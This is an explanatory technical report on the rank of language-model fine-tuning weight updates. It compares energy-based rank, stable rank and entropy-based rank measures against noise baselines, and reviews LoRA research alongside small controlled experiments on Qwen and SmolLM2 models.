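# How the rank of fine-tuning weight updates grows with training data and training time

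## What the rank of a weight update measures

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model already trained on a very large body of text. It changes the numbers inside the model, called weights. The rank of a weight update is one way to describe how simple or diffuse that change is. It counts the independent directions in which training moved a given part of the model. Rank matters in practice because the most popular method for reducing the computing resources that fine-tuning needs can only make low-rank changes. The best-known measurement, on a model with 7 billion parameters, found ranks 10 to 100 times larger than that method usually allows. How surprising this is depends a lot on how rank is defined.

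### Updates, adapters and the low-rank hypothesis

Most of a language model's parameters sit in a few hundred weight matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. A layer multiplies its input, itself a long list of numbers, by such a matrix to produce its output. In Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, a typical attention matrix has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, so nearly 17 million entries. Full fine-tuning lets every one of them change. Subtracting the matrix at the start from the matrix at the end gives the weight update:

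$$\Delta W = W_{\text{fine-tuned}} - W_{\text{start}}$$

Any matrix breaks up into a sum of very simple ones, a step called the singular value decomposition:

$$\Delta W = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^\top + \dots$$

Each term responds to a single direction of the input, $v_i$, and shifts the output along a single direction, $u_i$. The singular value $\sigma_i$ is the strength of that shift, and by convention the terms run from strongest to weakest. The rank of the update is the number of nonzero singular values. The squares of the singular values add up to the matrix's energy, which is the sum of its squared entries, so each direction's share of the energy is $\sigma_i^2$ divided by that sum.

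The cheap method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It freezes the original matrix and trains two thin ones, whose product it adds. In the notation of Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article from an AI company, the result is

$$W' = W + \gamma BA$$

where $\gamma$ is a constant. $A$ has $r$ rows and $B$ has $r$ columns, which makes $BA$ a sum of $r$ single-direction terms, and so its rank cannot exceed $r$. The person running the training chooses this adapter rank in advance. For a matrix with $d_{in}$ inputs and $d_{out}$ outputs, the adapter has $r(d_{in} + d_{out})$ trainable parameters, against $d_{in} \times d_{out}$ for the full matrix. With $r = 16$ on a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix that comes to 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or 0.8%. Most LoRA papers use ranks from 8 to 64, according to Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*.

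It is not obvious that a low-rank update should be enough. Biderman and colleagues write that the original case for LoRA rested partly on the hypothesis that fine-tuning in general makes only a low-rank change to each weight matrix, so capping the rank loses little. They add that the earlier work behind this hypothesis used tasks that are easy for modern models, and certainly easier than programming or mathematics.

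LoRA updates have low rank by construction, so LoRA runs cannot test the hypothesis about full fine-tuning, which does not cap the rank. If full fine-tuning puts nearly all of its change in a few dozen directions, an adapter of rank 64 could copy the result almost exactly, but it could not if the change is spread over thousands of directions. Even then, the adapter might produce an equally good model with a different update.

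The term "low-rank" has several other senses in this literature. *An Overview of Low-Rank Structures in the Training and Adaptation* (Balzano, Ding and colleagues, 2026) applies it to weights, adapters, gradients and activations (a layer's outputs), and one of these can have low rank when another does not. For instance, a LoRA adapter has low rank, but the matrix $W'$ produced by adding it to the original weights generally does not.

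The updates that researchers measure also come from different amounts and kinds of training. Continued pretraining extends the model's original training, predicting the next token (a word or fragment of one) in raw text or code, and usually runs to billions of tokens. Biderman and colleagues used up to 20 billion. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), also called instruction tuning, trains on prompts paired with the desired answers. Biderman and colleagues' two SFT datasets hold 73 million and 103 million tokens. Post-training means all the training after pretraining that turns a base model into an assistant or a reasoning model, including SFT and often reinforcement learning.

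### Softer measures of rank

The strict rank of a weight update is the number of its singular values that are not exactly zero. Thousands of small training steps on different examples will hardly ever produce an exact zero, so almost every update in practice has full rank. A 4,096-wide update therefore has a strict rank of 4,096 whether nearly all of the change lies in three directions or is spread evenly over all 4,096. Counting only the singular values above some cut-off, say 1% of the largest, helps a little, but the result then depends on an arbitrary choice of cut-off.

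So studies turn to measures that take account of how strong each direction is. Dividing each squared singular value by the total energy gives the fraction that its direction holds, $p_i = \sigma_i^2 / (\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + \dots)$. The 90% energy rank is the smallest number of directions that together hold 90% of the energy:

$$k_{0.9} = \min \Big\{ k : \sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i \ge 0.9 \Big\}$$

The 10-to-100-fold result is based on the 90% energy rank, which is called there the rank needed to explain 90% of the variance. Balzano and colleagues describe a classical theorem that the best rank-$r$ approximation of a matrix keeps its $r$ strongest directions and misses exactly the energy of the rest. The 90% energy rank is therefore the lowest rank at which a LoRA adapter could reproduce a given update while missing no more than a tenth of its energy.

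Stable rank compares the total energy with that of the strongest direction alone:

$$\mathrm{sr} = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2} = \frac{1}{p_1}$$

It equals the full count of directions when all are equally strong and drops towards 1 when a single direction dominates. Entropy effective rank takes the singular values themselves instead of their squares, turns them into shares $q_i = \sigma_i / \sum_j \sigma_j$, and computes

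$$\mathrm{eRank} = \exp \Big( -\sum_i q_i \log q_i \Big)$$

Entropy here is the usual measure of how evenly a set of shares is spread. Because nothing is squared, weak directions count for more than in the other two formulas.

A toy example shows how far apart the answers can lie. Take a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix with ten singular values equal to 10 and the remaining 990 equal to 1. The ten strong directions hold an energy of 10 × 100 = 1,000 and the weak tail holds 990, for a total of 1,990. Ninety percent of that is 1,791. The strong directions supply 1,000 of it, and the other 791 has to come from the tail at one unit per direction, so the 90% energy rank is 10 + 791 = 801. The stable rank is 1,990 / 100 = 19.9. By one measure the matrix uses four-fifths of its directions and by the other it uses about twenty. (The entropy effective rank is 882.)

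Both figures are correct. They differ because the two formulas give different weights to the half of the energy concentrated in ten directions and the half spread thinly over all the others. Real updates have the same general shape, and the measures also differ widely on them.

For any matrix, the 90% energy rank is at least nine-tenths of the stable rank, and usually well above it, because no direction holds more energy than the strongest one. A smaller stable rank is therefore not in itself a discovery. None of the three measures depends on the size of the update. Multiplying every entry by a thousand leaves all three unchanged, and a tiny change to the weights can have a very high rank.

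### The noise baseline

A value of 801 out of 1,000 is hard to interpret without a comparison. The natural comparison is a matrix of the same shape with no structure, whose entries are independent random draws from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. A rank measure's value on such a matrix is its noise baseline. Altaf (2026), an independent researcher, argues in the preprint *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* for reporting this baseline beside every rank measure of an update.

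For large matrices one can work the baseline out on paper. The Marchenko–Pastur law, a standard result about random matrices, gives the distribution of the squared singular values. If the matrix is square, of width $n$, and its entries have variance $1/n$, the squared singular values $x$ lie between 0 and 4 with density

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{2\pi} \sqrt{\frac{4 - x}{x}}$$

The squared singular values average 1, so the total energy is $n$. The largest is close to 4, and dividing the total by it gives a stable rank of about $n/4$, or 1,024 for a matrix 4,096 wide.

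The 90% energy rank takes one more step. Substitute $x = 4\cos^2\theta$ and count the directions from the strongest downwards, as $\theta$ runs from 0 to $\pi/2$. The share of directions counted so far, and the share of the energy they hold, are

$$D(\theta) = \frac{2\theta - \sin 2\theta}{\pi}, \qquad E(\theta) = \frac{2\theta - \tfrac{1}{2}\sin 4\theta}{\pi}$$

Setting $E(\theta) = 0.9$ gives $\theta \approx 1.164$, where $D(\theta) \approx 0.51$. In pure noise, then, about 51% of the directions (about 2,090 of 4,096) hold 90% of the energy. The same density puts the entropy effective rank of square noise at about 80% of the width. The 51% and 80% figures are this report's own calculations from the law, not published measurements.

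| Measure, as a share of the width | Toy matrix | Square Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| 90% energy rank | 80% | 51% |
| Entropy effective rank | 88% | 80% |
| Stable rank | 2% | 25% |

The toy matrix is more spread out than noise when measured by 90% energy rank, because the tail of its singular values is perfectly level, while the singular values of a square random matrix fall towards zero. When measured by stable rank, it is about twelve times more concentrated than noise. Whether an update seems "close to random" or "far from random" can therefore depend on the measure.

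Shape matters as well. For a Gaussian matrix of $m$ by $n$ entries, Altaf gives the stable rank as approximately

$$\frac{mn}{(\sqrt{m} + \sqrt{n})^2}$$

which reduces to $n/4$ when $m = n$. He checked it on the difference between two random initialisations of a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. As a fraction of the maximum rank, the square matrices came out at 0.25, as predicted, and the long ones of 896 by 4,864 at 0.49, also as predicted. The singular values of an oblong random matrix bunch together and stay away from zero, so all three baselines are higher there. A figure averaged over matrices of mixed shapes, as many published ones are, needs a baseline averaged over the same shapes, and the 51% and the quarter apply to square matrices only.

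Altaf found that pretrained weights are more concentrated than Gaussian noise even before fine-tuning, and so is the difference between two trained models with different starting points. Being more concentrated than noise is therefore evidence of some structure, but it doesn't show that the structure came from the fine-tuning data.

### Three questions about rank

To find the rank of an update, researchers decompose $\Delta W$ and specify a measure of rank. The calculation above gives the rank that noise would show. The rank a task needs can't be found by decomposition alone, because it depends on how well the model performs. To find it, researchers have to cap the rank, either by training adapters of different sizes or by cutting a finished update down to its strongest directions, and then test whether the model still does as well.

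For the same training run, the number of directions an update occupies can differ widely from the number that are useful. Suppose an update to a 4,096-wide square matrix needs 2,000 directions to capture 90% of its energy. This high rank contradicts the idea that full fine-tuning by itself produces an update with a rank as low as a LoRA adapter's. But a matrix of random noise would need about 2,090 directions, so the figure is compatible with a modest number of useful directions plus scatter from training, and equally compatible with all 2,000 being useful.

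Biderman and colleagues note that although full fine-tuning tends to find high-rank solutions, low-rank ones may still exist, and that reconstructing a weight matrix may take a higher rank than the downstream task does. Their caution is justified because energy measures how much the weights moved, which is only a rough guide to how much the model's behaviour changed. If a layer's inputs were spread evenly in all directions, the energy of the update would be proportional to the average squared change in the layer's output. Real inputs are heavily concentrated in some directions, so a weak direction of the update can matter a great deal if the inputs often line up with it, and a strong one can have little effect if they rarely do.

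Two updates with the same singular values can affect a model very differently. Altaf took the base version of Qwen3-0.6B and added to each matrix an update with exactly the singular values of the real post-training update but with random directions. Every rank measure gives the same value for the two updates. The random update cut accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems from 59.5% to 5.8%, whereas the real update produces the instruct version of the model, which scores 64.5% in its own chat format. The experiment covers only one small model and one benchmark, but at any scale the rank measures depend only on the singular values, while what a model can do also depends on the directions.

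## Checkpoints of one model trained on up to 20 billion tokens of code

The best-known evidence that full fine-tuning makes high-rank changes comes from a single experiment. Biderman and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B further on Python code, saved checkpoints along the way, and decomposed the weight updates. The experiment was a small part of a paper about how well LoRA performs, and its main result takes up one plot and a few sentences.

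### One run with eight stopping points

Biderman and colleagues trained the model on a 20-billion-token subset of StarCoder-Python, the Python part of a large collection of permissively licensed code from GitHub. Each training step processed 192 sequences of 4,096 tokens, or about 786,000 tokens, so the full run took roughly 25,400 steps. Full fine-tuning changed the seven weight matrices in each of the model's 32 layers. In each layer, four matrices belong to the attention block, which combines information from different positions in the text, and three belong to the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block, which processes each position on its own.

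The versions had seen 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 20 billion tokens. Training runs usually end by lowering the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, towards zero. A model stopped halfway would miss this cooldown and compare badly with one that had finished. So Biderman and colleagues trained once for the full 20 billion tokens, then made each shorter version by going back to an earlier checkpoint and retraining the last 20% of that version's duration with a falling learning rate. The 8-billion-token version, for example, shares roughly its first 6.4 billion tokens with the main run and is trained separately for the last 1.6 billion.

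The eight versions are therefore not independent experiments. Each longer version continues nearly the same path as the shorter ones, so the design is good for studying how an update grows. But it doesn't show how much the ranks would vary between runs with different random seeds.

The first checkpoint, at 0.25 billion tokens, also comes early in training. The model had taken only about 318 steps, and the learning rate was due to climb for the first 1,000. The optimiser, LionW, moves each weight by no more than the learning rate at each step (apart from a negligible decay term). With a linear climb to a peak rate of 0.00001, no weight can have moved by more than about 0.0005 by that point, so the rank measured there is that of a very small change.

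### How high the ranks are

Biderman and colleagues computed the 90% energy rank of the update to each matrix, across layers and amounts of training. They report that after 0.25 billion tokens the ranks were already 10 to 100 times larger than typical adapter ranks, and that they increased with more data. Updates to MLP matrices had higher ranks than updates to attention matrices, and the first and last layers seemed to have lower ranks than the middle ones.

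The range "10 to 100 times" is loose because typical adapter ranks vary from 8 to 64. For an adapter of rank 16, it means 160 to 1,600 directions out of a possible 4,096. For an adapter of rank 64, the upper end would be 6,400, which exceeds the 4,096 possible.

Leon Ericsson's blog notes on the paper, from May 2024, give narrower ranges of 1,000 to 2,000 directions for attention matrices and 2,000 to 2,800 for MLP matrices. Ericsson apparently read these off the plot by eye, so they are rough, but they fit the one matrix that Biderman and colleagues examine more closely in an appendix. The update to that matrix, the query matrix (one of the four attention matrices) of layer 26, needs more than 1,500 directions. Ericsson's two ranges together give a better idea of the multiples involved.

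| Adapter rank | 10 to 100 times this rank | 1,000 to 2,800 directions as a multiple of it |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 80 to 800 | 125 to 350 |
| 16 | 160 to 1,600 | 63 to 175 |
| 64 | 640 to 6,400 | 16 to 44 |
| 256 | 2,560 to 25,600 | 4 to 11 |

The last row shows the largest adapter that Biderman and colleagues trained, which is not a typical one. Even this adapter has about a quarter of the rank needed to capture 90% of the energy in the lowest-rank updates.

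The attention updates have ranks of 1,000 to 2,000. These are far higher than an adapter's rank but unremarkable compared with noise, since they range from about half the noise value of 2,090 to just below it.

### How steeply they rise

The rank's growth rate is harder to determine because Biderman and colleagues don't state it or tabulate the plotted values, and Ericsson's notes don't separate the checkpoints.

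His ranges still give a rough bound if they cover every layer and every amount of training. In that case, no attention matrix more than doubled its rank between 0.25 and 20 billion tokens, and no MLP matrix increased its rank by more than 40%, while the amount of data grew 80-fold. At least half of the final rank was therefore present after the first 318 steps. If the ranges describe only the longest-trained version, the early ranks could be lower and the rise steeper.

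The same uncertainty applies to whether the rise flattens. It must eventually, since even an update with 4,096 equally strong directions would have a 90% energy rank of only 3,687. The attention updates may also have had little room left to grow, because the top of their range is within 5% of the noise value, which an update can exceed only if its strengths are more even than those of a random matrix. But neither point establishes whether growth slowed between 0.25 and 20 billion tokens, or where.

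### Matrix shape and layer position

Part of the difference between MLP and attention matrices comes from their shapes. In Llama-2-7B, the attention matrices are square, while the MLP matrices measure 4,096 by 11,008. Both have a maximum rank of 4,096, but the noise baseline is higher for the MLP shape, at about 2,900 directions compared with 2,090 for the square shape.

Dividing each range by its own noise baseline removes much of the gap. The attention updates then run from 48% to 96% of the baseline, and the MLP updates from 69% to 97%. The upper ends are nearly equal, but at the lower end the MLP updates are still closer to noise. Matrix shape may therefore not explain the whole gap, though ranges read off a plot aren't enough to tell.

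Altaf fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B on Python files and measured the stable rank of the updates. As a share of the maximum rank, it averaged 3.1% for the query matrices and 5.7% for the gate matrices, which belong to the MLP block. This gap mostly reflects the shapes of the matrices rather than a difference between attention and MLP. Noise matrices of the same shapes have values of 25.2% and 49.2%, so both kinds of update are at about 12% of their noise baseline.

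Matrix shape can't explain the lower ranks in the first and last layers, because each type of matrix has the same shape in every layer of Llama-2-7B. Pure noise would give each type about the same rank in every layer, so the drop at both ends is some of the better evidence in this experiment that the updates have structure. Stable rank follows the same pattern in Altaf's code runs. From the first quarter of the network to the last, it averages 9.1%, 9.7%, 10.4% and 8.4% on Qwen2.5-0.5B, and 3.0%, 3.8%, 4.3% and 2.7% on SmolLM2-360M.

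### Gaussian noise and the word "learns"

Biderman and colleagues also compared the singular values of the original matrix, the fine-tuned matrix and the update. The original and fine-tuned matrices had almost the same singular values, and the update had a spectrum of similar shape but smaller scale. The researchers suggest that there is "nothing extraordinary" about this, because adding a small amount of Gaussian noise to a matrix gives similar spectra.

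Their demonstration uses synthetic matrices instead of Llama's weights. Let $A$ and $B$ be two 1,000 by 1,000 matrices with independent standard Gaussian entries, and add a tenth of one to the other:

$$A' = A + 0.1B$$

$A'$ is also a Gaussian matrix, with entries of variance $1 + 0.1^2 = 1.01$, so its singular values are larger than those of $A$ by a factor of about $\sqrt{1.01} \approx 1.005$. This half-percent change is too small to see on a plot. But the difference between the two matrices, $0.1B$, is noise, and it takes about 510 of its 1,000 directions to capture 90% of its energy. A high-rank update can therefore leave the spectrum nearly unchanged even when nothing has been learned.

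In their abstract, Biderman and colleagues write that full fine-tuning "learns perturbations" with a rank 10 to 100 times that of typical LoRA configurations. The experiment shows that the update occupies that many directions. The word "learns" also suggests that the training data supplied the content of all of them, which the experiment does not show.

A 4,096-wide square update could have half of its energy in a handful of strong directions and the other half scattered as Gaussian noise. Reaching 90% of the total energy would then take 40 percentage points from the noise, or 80% of the noise's own energy. The strongest 39% of noise directions hold that much, so the update's 90% energy rank is about 1,580, close to the middle of the 1,000 to 2,000 range for attention. With three-quarters of the energy in the strong directions, the rank is still about 970. The attention range is therefore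 compatible with anywhere from about a quarter to nearly nine-tenths of the energy being scattered.

Real updates may not be made this way, and the model got better at Python during the run, so at least part of the change was learning.

The rise in rank over time is ambiguous in a similar way. If noise had only accumulated, the rank would have stayed the same, so a rising rank means that the mix changed. Later training may have added useful directions, or the scattered part may have grown faster than the strong part. In the mixture above, reducing the share of energy in the handful of strong directions from three-quarters to a half raises the rank from about 970 to 1,580 without adding any useful directions.

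There is also a reason not to rely on the full weight matrix to detect learning. By Weyl's inequality, adding an update to a matrix shifts each singular value by no more than the update's largest singular value. A small update therefore barely changes the large singular values, whatever the update contains. Altaf checked this on seven pairs of released base and instruct models, using the entropy effective rank of the full weight matrices. Real updates and random updates of the same size both changed it by at most 0.5%, but the real ones changed it 1.6 to 3.8 times less. This suggests that "nothing extraordinary" fairly describes a plot of the spectrum but is a bit too strong as a description of the update.

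### One model, one corpus and one optimiser

All the rank measurements come from one 7-billion-parameter model, trained on one body of Python code with the LionW optimiser. The heading of that part of the paper refers to both code and math, but the rank plot covers only the StarCoder run. Biderman and colleagues also trained on up to 20 billion tokens of mathematical web pages but don't report the ranks of those updates.

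Some of the high rank might come from the optimiser, Lion, rather than from the data. Lion uses only the sign of each entry in a running average of the gradients (the directions in which each weight should move to reduce the error), and moves every weight by the same amount. Replacing the entries of a matrix with their signs generally raises its rank, unless the matrix has rank one.

Altaf trained both of his models on code with a different optimiser, AdamW, using three passes over slightly less than two million tokens of Python. The updates had a 90% energy rank of 54% of the maximum on Qwen2.5-0.5B and 43% on SmolLM2-360M, against 72% and 66% for noise. High-rank updates from code therefore don't depend on Lion or on billions of tokens. When he trained on about 2.6 times more code, the stable rank rose in both models, the same direction as the Llama result.

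This is a partial replication at best. Both models have less than a tenth of Llama-2-7B's parameters, the growth and layer results use stable rank instead of the 90% energy rank, and the runs are far too short to test the rise in rank between 0.25 and 20 billion tokens.

Another limitation is that the models in the StarCoder run differed in how much they had learned as well as in training method, since the LoRA models were also worse at writing code. This makes it harder to tell whether the high rank accounts for some of the performance gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning, as Biderman and colleagues suggest it may. Shuttleworth and colleagues make this point about the earlier literature in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024), writing that, as far as they know, nobody before them had compared the rank of the two kinds of update on tasks where both methods performed equally well.

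Biderman and colleagues caution that low-rank solutions may still exist. Full fine-tuning does not penalize high rank, so if many different updates would fit the code about equally well and most of them have high rank, training will usually end at a high-rank one even if a low-rank one would also work.

### The result does not cover instruction data

People often cite this experiment as a finding about fine-tuning in general, including instruction tuning. Altaf, for instance, says it shows that full fine-tuning updates need a rank 10 to 100 times larger than typical LoRA ranks, without mentioning the kind of training. Ericsson's notes apply it to "code and math".

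Biderman and colleagues measured the ranks only for continued pretraining on about 20 billion tokens, as they say in their discussion. They add that the same analysis on instruction data might show that full fine-tuning "does not tend to be as high rank". Their abstract introduces both continued pretraining and instruction tuning on about 100,000 prompt-response pairs, then states the rank result without tying it to either, so a reader would naturally assume that it holds for both.

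There is some reason to take that possibility seriously, because in the same paper adapters of rank 256 matched full fine-tuning on instruction data but fell short of it in continued pretraining. However, this result concerns the rank that the task needs, and an instruction-tuning update could have a high rank even if the task doesn't need it.

It isn't clear in which direction to extrapolate from the earliest StarCoder checkpoint to fill the gap. The code instruction dataset has 73 million tokens, less than a third of what the model had seen by that checkpoint. If rank depends on the amount of text, one pass over the dataset should produce an update with a lower rank than any on Biderman and colleagues' plot. But the dataset has about 110,000 examples, so at 192 examples per step, one pass takes around 570 steps, compared to 318 for the first checkpoint. If rank depends mainly on the number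 of steps, one pass over a small instruction dataset could be enough to reach the high ranks seen on code.

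## Small controlled runs that vary the data and the number of steps

Biderman and colleagues left open whether instruction tuning also produces high-rank updates. Altaf tested this by training two small models separately on Python code, instructions, Wikipedia articles and scrambled text, using the same settings so that the kinds of data could be compared. His longer runs on code give preliminary evidence of what more training does. The models have only 360 and 500 million parameters, the preprint is still under review, and Altaf has not yet released the code or saved singular values.

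### Four datasets and one recipe

Altaf fine-tuned the base versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B and SmolLM2-360M, updating every weight except the embeddings, which turn tokens into vectors. The instruction data were 10,000 prompts with answers from Alpaca-cleaned. He made the scrambled text by shuffling the words within each of the Wikipedia documents, which keeps the word frequencies but removes almost everything else a model could learn.

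One pass over any of these datasets was about 1.75 million tokens for Qwen and 1.9 million for SmolLM2, and each run made three passes. In total, a run processed less than a fortieth as much text as was used to train the first StarCoder checkpoint.

Runs with the same number of training tokens took different numbers of steps because their sequences differed in length. Each step used 16 sequences of at most 512 tokens. Python files nearly fill this limit, while the average instruction example has only about 175 tokens. The code runs therefore took about 700 steps, compared with 1,840 for instructions and 1,900 to 2,100 for the two kinds of Wikipedia text.

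### Why a nearly full-rank update can also be concentrated

The table gives five rank measures for the two instruction updates. Each is a share of the maximum rank, averaged over all attention and MLP matrices. The participation ratio, $1/\sum_i p_i^2$, weights strong directions more than the 90% energy rank does and less than stable rank does. The noise columns come from the difference between two untrained copies of the same model.

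| Measure | Qwen, instructions | Qwen, noise | SmolLM2, instructions | SmolLM2, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular values above 1% of the largest | 0.973 | 0.996 | 0.951 | 0.996 |
| Entropy effective rank | 0.816 | 0.928 | 0.755 | 0.908 |
| 90% energy rank | 0.541 | 0.716 | 0.439 | 0.659 |
| Participation ratio | 0.381 | 0.754 | 0.145 | 0.668 |
| Stable rank | 0.097 | 0.436 | 0.025 | 0.354 |

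The simple count in the first row puts the Qwen update 2% below noise. The 90% energy rank puts it 24% below, and stable rank 78% below. (Noise has a 90% energy rank of 0.716 here, higher than the 0.51 of a square matrix, because five of the seven kinds of matrix in Qwen2.5-0.5B are oblong.)

A calculation shows how the same singular values can give such different ranks. A square noise matrix 896 wide, the size of Qwen's query matrices, needs about 457 directions to hold 90% of its energy and has a stable rank of 224. If one direction grows until it holds 4% of the total energy, the stable rank drops to 25, because it equals one divided by the strongest direction's share. But the other directions still hold 96% of the energy, so the 90% energy rank falls only to about 452.

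Real updates have several strong directions. When Altaf removed the strongest one from each Qwen instruction update, the stable rank rose only to 0.126, far below the 0.440 for noise with its strongest direction also removed. Below the strong directions, the singular values decline slowly, and this tail holds most of the energy. Counting measures mainly reflect the tail and stable rank mainly reflects the top, so the same update can be both high-rank and concentrated.

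The first row also depends heavily on its cut-off. Raising the cut-off from 1% to 10% of the largest singular value lowers the count for the Qwen update from 97% to 79%, while the count for noise stays at 96%.

The updates are also more concentrated than the pretrained weights, which have stable ranks of 0.178 in Qwen and 0.140 in SmolLM2.

### Ten thousand instructions already use half the directions

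After three passes over 10,000 examples, the Qwen instruction update already has a 90% energy rank of 0.541, meaning that it takes about 54% of the available directions to capture 90% of the update's energy. For a matrix with 896 possible directions, that is about 485 directions, or 8 to 60 times the usual adapter ranks.

| Training data | Steps (Qwen / SmolLM2) | 90% energy rank (Qwen / SmolLM2) | Stable rank (Qwen / SmolLM2) |
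|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 1,840 / 1,840 | 0.541 / 0.439 | 0.097 / 0.025 |
| Wikipedia | 1,910 / 2,080 | 0.531 / 0.425 | 0.093 / 0.020 |
| Python code | 680 / 720 | 0.543 / 0.432 | 0.094 / 0.034 |
| Scrambled Wikipedia | 1,920 / 2,090 | 0.440 / 0.275 | 0.042 / 0.009 |

Altaf found almost no difference in 90% energy rank between instructions and code at equal token counts. His code runs were as short as his instruction runs, so they don't show how a typical instruction dataset would compare with 20 billion tokens of code.

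The result does show that a small amount of text can produce a high-rank update if it provides enough steps. A further run suggests that even 1,840 steps may be more than necessary. Starting from the instruction-tuned Qwen model, Altaf applied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. This run took 570 steps and moved the weights about an eighth as far as the instruction tuning had, but the 90% energy rank of the DPO update was still 0.536. On Qwen, four kinds of training with 570 to 1,910 steps all ended between 0.53 and 0.55. The Llama experiment fits this pattern, since its ranks were already high after about 318 steps. However, Altaf measured only finished runs, so it is not known how early his updates reached this level.

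Supervised training can also produce high-rank updates on data that isn't chat-style. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* reports effective ranks consistently above 400 for the updates from fully fine-tuning RoBERTa, an older language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

On Qwen, the three ordinary kinds of text also produce nearly the same stable rank, with every difference below 0.005. On SmolLM2 they differ, with code producing the least concentrated updates and Wikipedia the most. These gaps are too large to be chance variation between runs, because no stable rank moved by more than 0.0003 when Altaf repeated the SmolLM2 runs with another random seed and another sample of data. Instructions fall between code and Wikipedia, so they have no distinctive effect on the update's rank. The training still differed in one way, because the instruction runs learned only from the answer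 tokens and the others from every token.

Updates with similar ranks can use different directions. Altaf compared the 16 strongest output directions of pairs of updates, on a scale where identical sets score 1 and random ones score 0.02 to 0.04. On SmolLM2, repeated runs on the same kind of data scored 0.34 to 0.51, while runs on different kinds of ordinary text scored 0.12 to 0.13. The gap was smaller on Qwen, with scores of 0.26 to 0.32 for the same kind of data and 0.20 to 0.22 for different kinds. In these runs, the choice of data affected which directions an update used more than how many it used.

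### Longer runs on code

Altaf trained both models on code again to test whether code differed from instructions only because its runs took fewer steps. This time he trained Qwen for 1,820 steps and SmolLM2 for 1,800. Each step used about as many tokens as before, so the longer runs needed 2.5 to 2.7 times as much code. Stable rank rose 21% on Qwen, from 0.094 to 0.114, and 24% on SmolLM2, from 0.034 to 0.042.

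Most of the rise remains after removing the strongest direction from each update. The increases are then 15% and 18%, so the longer runs also spread their energy more evenly among the other directions. The longer runs kept some of the shorter runs' strong directions. The top 16 directions of the short and long code updates overlapped by 0.37 on Qwen and 0.54 on SmolLM2, compared with 0.26 and 0.34 for two short code runs with different seeds.

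Altaf did not repeat the longer runs with a second seed. The short code runs changed by less than 0.001 when repeated, so chance is an unlikely explanation for a rise of 0.008 or 0.020, but one repeat of a short run is weak evidence of how much long runs vary. He gives only the stable rank for the longer runs, so it is unknown whether their 90% energy rank also rose, as it did in the Llama experiment.

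The bigger problem for interpretation is that the longer runs increased both the number of steps and the amount of code each model saw, and either could have raised the rank. Eight passes over the original code sample would have taken about 1,800 steps without any new text, and comparing that run with the existing two would separate the effects. Altaf lists this among the study's limitations.

His other runs show that neither the number of steps nor the number of tokens alone determines stable rank, and that the kind of text also matters. The short code run on SmolLM2 had the highest value among the three kinds of ordinary text, but it would have had the lowest if only the number of steps mattered. The three values range from 0.020 to 0.034, but they would have been equal if only the number of tokens mattered.

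Measurements during a single run, mostly in other kinds of training, do not show a steady rise in rank. *Low-rank Optimization Trajectories Modeling for LLM RLVR Acceleration* (2026) covers reinforcement learning in which a program checks the model's answers. The strongest direction's share of the update's energy grows early in training, under both full fine-tuning and LoRA. The update therefore becomes more concentrated at first, and its stable rank must fall. This need not conflict with the code result, which compares the end points of two runs.

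Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization*, tracked a rank-64 LoRA adapter on Qwen2.5-0.5B through 837 steps of preference tuning. Its median entropy effective rank was 43.6 at step 31, 41.5 at step 93, 42.6 at step 217 and 42.0 at the end. The rank varied by only about 5% and could not exceed 64, so this run is weak evidence about growth over hundreds or thousands of directions. It does show that a rank measure can fall and then partly recover within one run. Zhang and colleagues also compared early and final singular values in 12 combinations of model, algorithm and data. In all 12, the leading directions became more dominant while a tail remained.

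Adapter measurements also depend on LoRA's scaling constant, usually written $\alpha/r$, which full fine-tuning lacks. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, adapters with a maximum rank of 768 trained on the same task had effective ranks consistently below 50 when $\alpha$ was 8, and apparently always above 100 when $\alpha$ was twice the maximum rank.

### Scrambled text and swapped preferences

Scrambled text gave the lowest ranks. Altaf's best-controlled comparison is between scrambled and ordinary Wikipedia text, because the two runs used the same documents and took almost the same number of steps. On Qwen, the two updates were also about the same size. Scrambling the words cut the stable rank by more than half on both models and raised the strongest direction's average share of the energy from 4% to 9% on Qwen, and from just under 10% to 21% on SmolLM2.

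The scrambled text produced a more concentrated update than the original text, even though it contains less to learn. One might expect the reverse if the breadth of an update were mostly random scatter left over from training. Ordinary text may spread an update over more directions because the model learns more different things from it. But the models also fitted the scrambled text badly, with a training loss (average prediction error) of 5.4 on Qwen against 2.2 for the original, and large persistent errors could concentrate an update for other reasons.

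Altaf tested whether scrambled text stands out because its update mainly pushes the model towards common words. In the late layers of Qwen, the strongest direction of the scrambled-text update did line up with word frequency, but so did the strongest directions of the instruction and code updates, so this doesn't explain the difference. He leaves the result unexplained, and he did not repeat the scrambled runs with a second seed.

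His preference-training control weakens the case for using rank as a measure of learning. He trained the control on the same 10,000 pairs of answers but swapped the better and worse answers in a random half, which left no consistent preference to learn. On about 190 unseen pairs, the model trained on real preferences favoured the better answer 65% of the time (74% with a second seed), compared with 51% for the control, which is close to chance. Yet the two updates had almost the same stable rank (0.053 and 0.055) and 90% energy rank. Their strongest directions overlapped about as much as those of two runs on real preferences.

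In this case, what the model learned about preferences barely affected the rank. But the two runs shared their prompts, their answers and half of their preference labels, so much of what they learned was probably the same. The preference learning was also fairly weak, and Altaf tested only one model.

### Weights that never moved

Altaf discarded his first round of runs because the updates were an artefact of how he had stored the weights. He had kept them in bf16, a 16-bit number format with only 8 significant binary digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring bf16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart. If a training step moves a weight by less than half that gap, the result rounds back to the old value. The next step then starts from that same value, so the weight can stay unchanged after any number of small steps.

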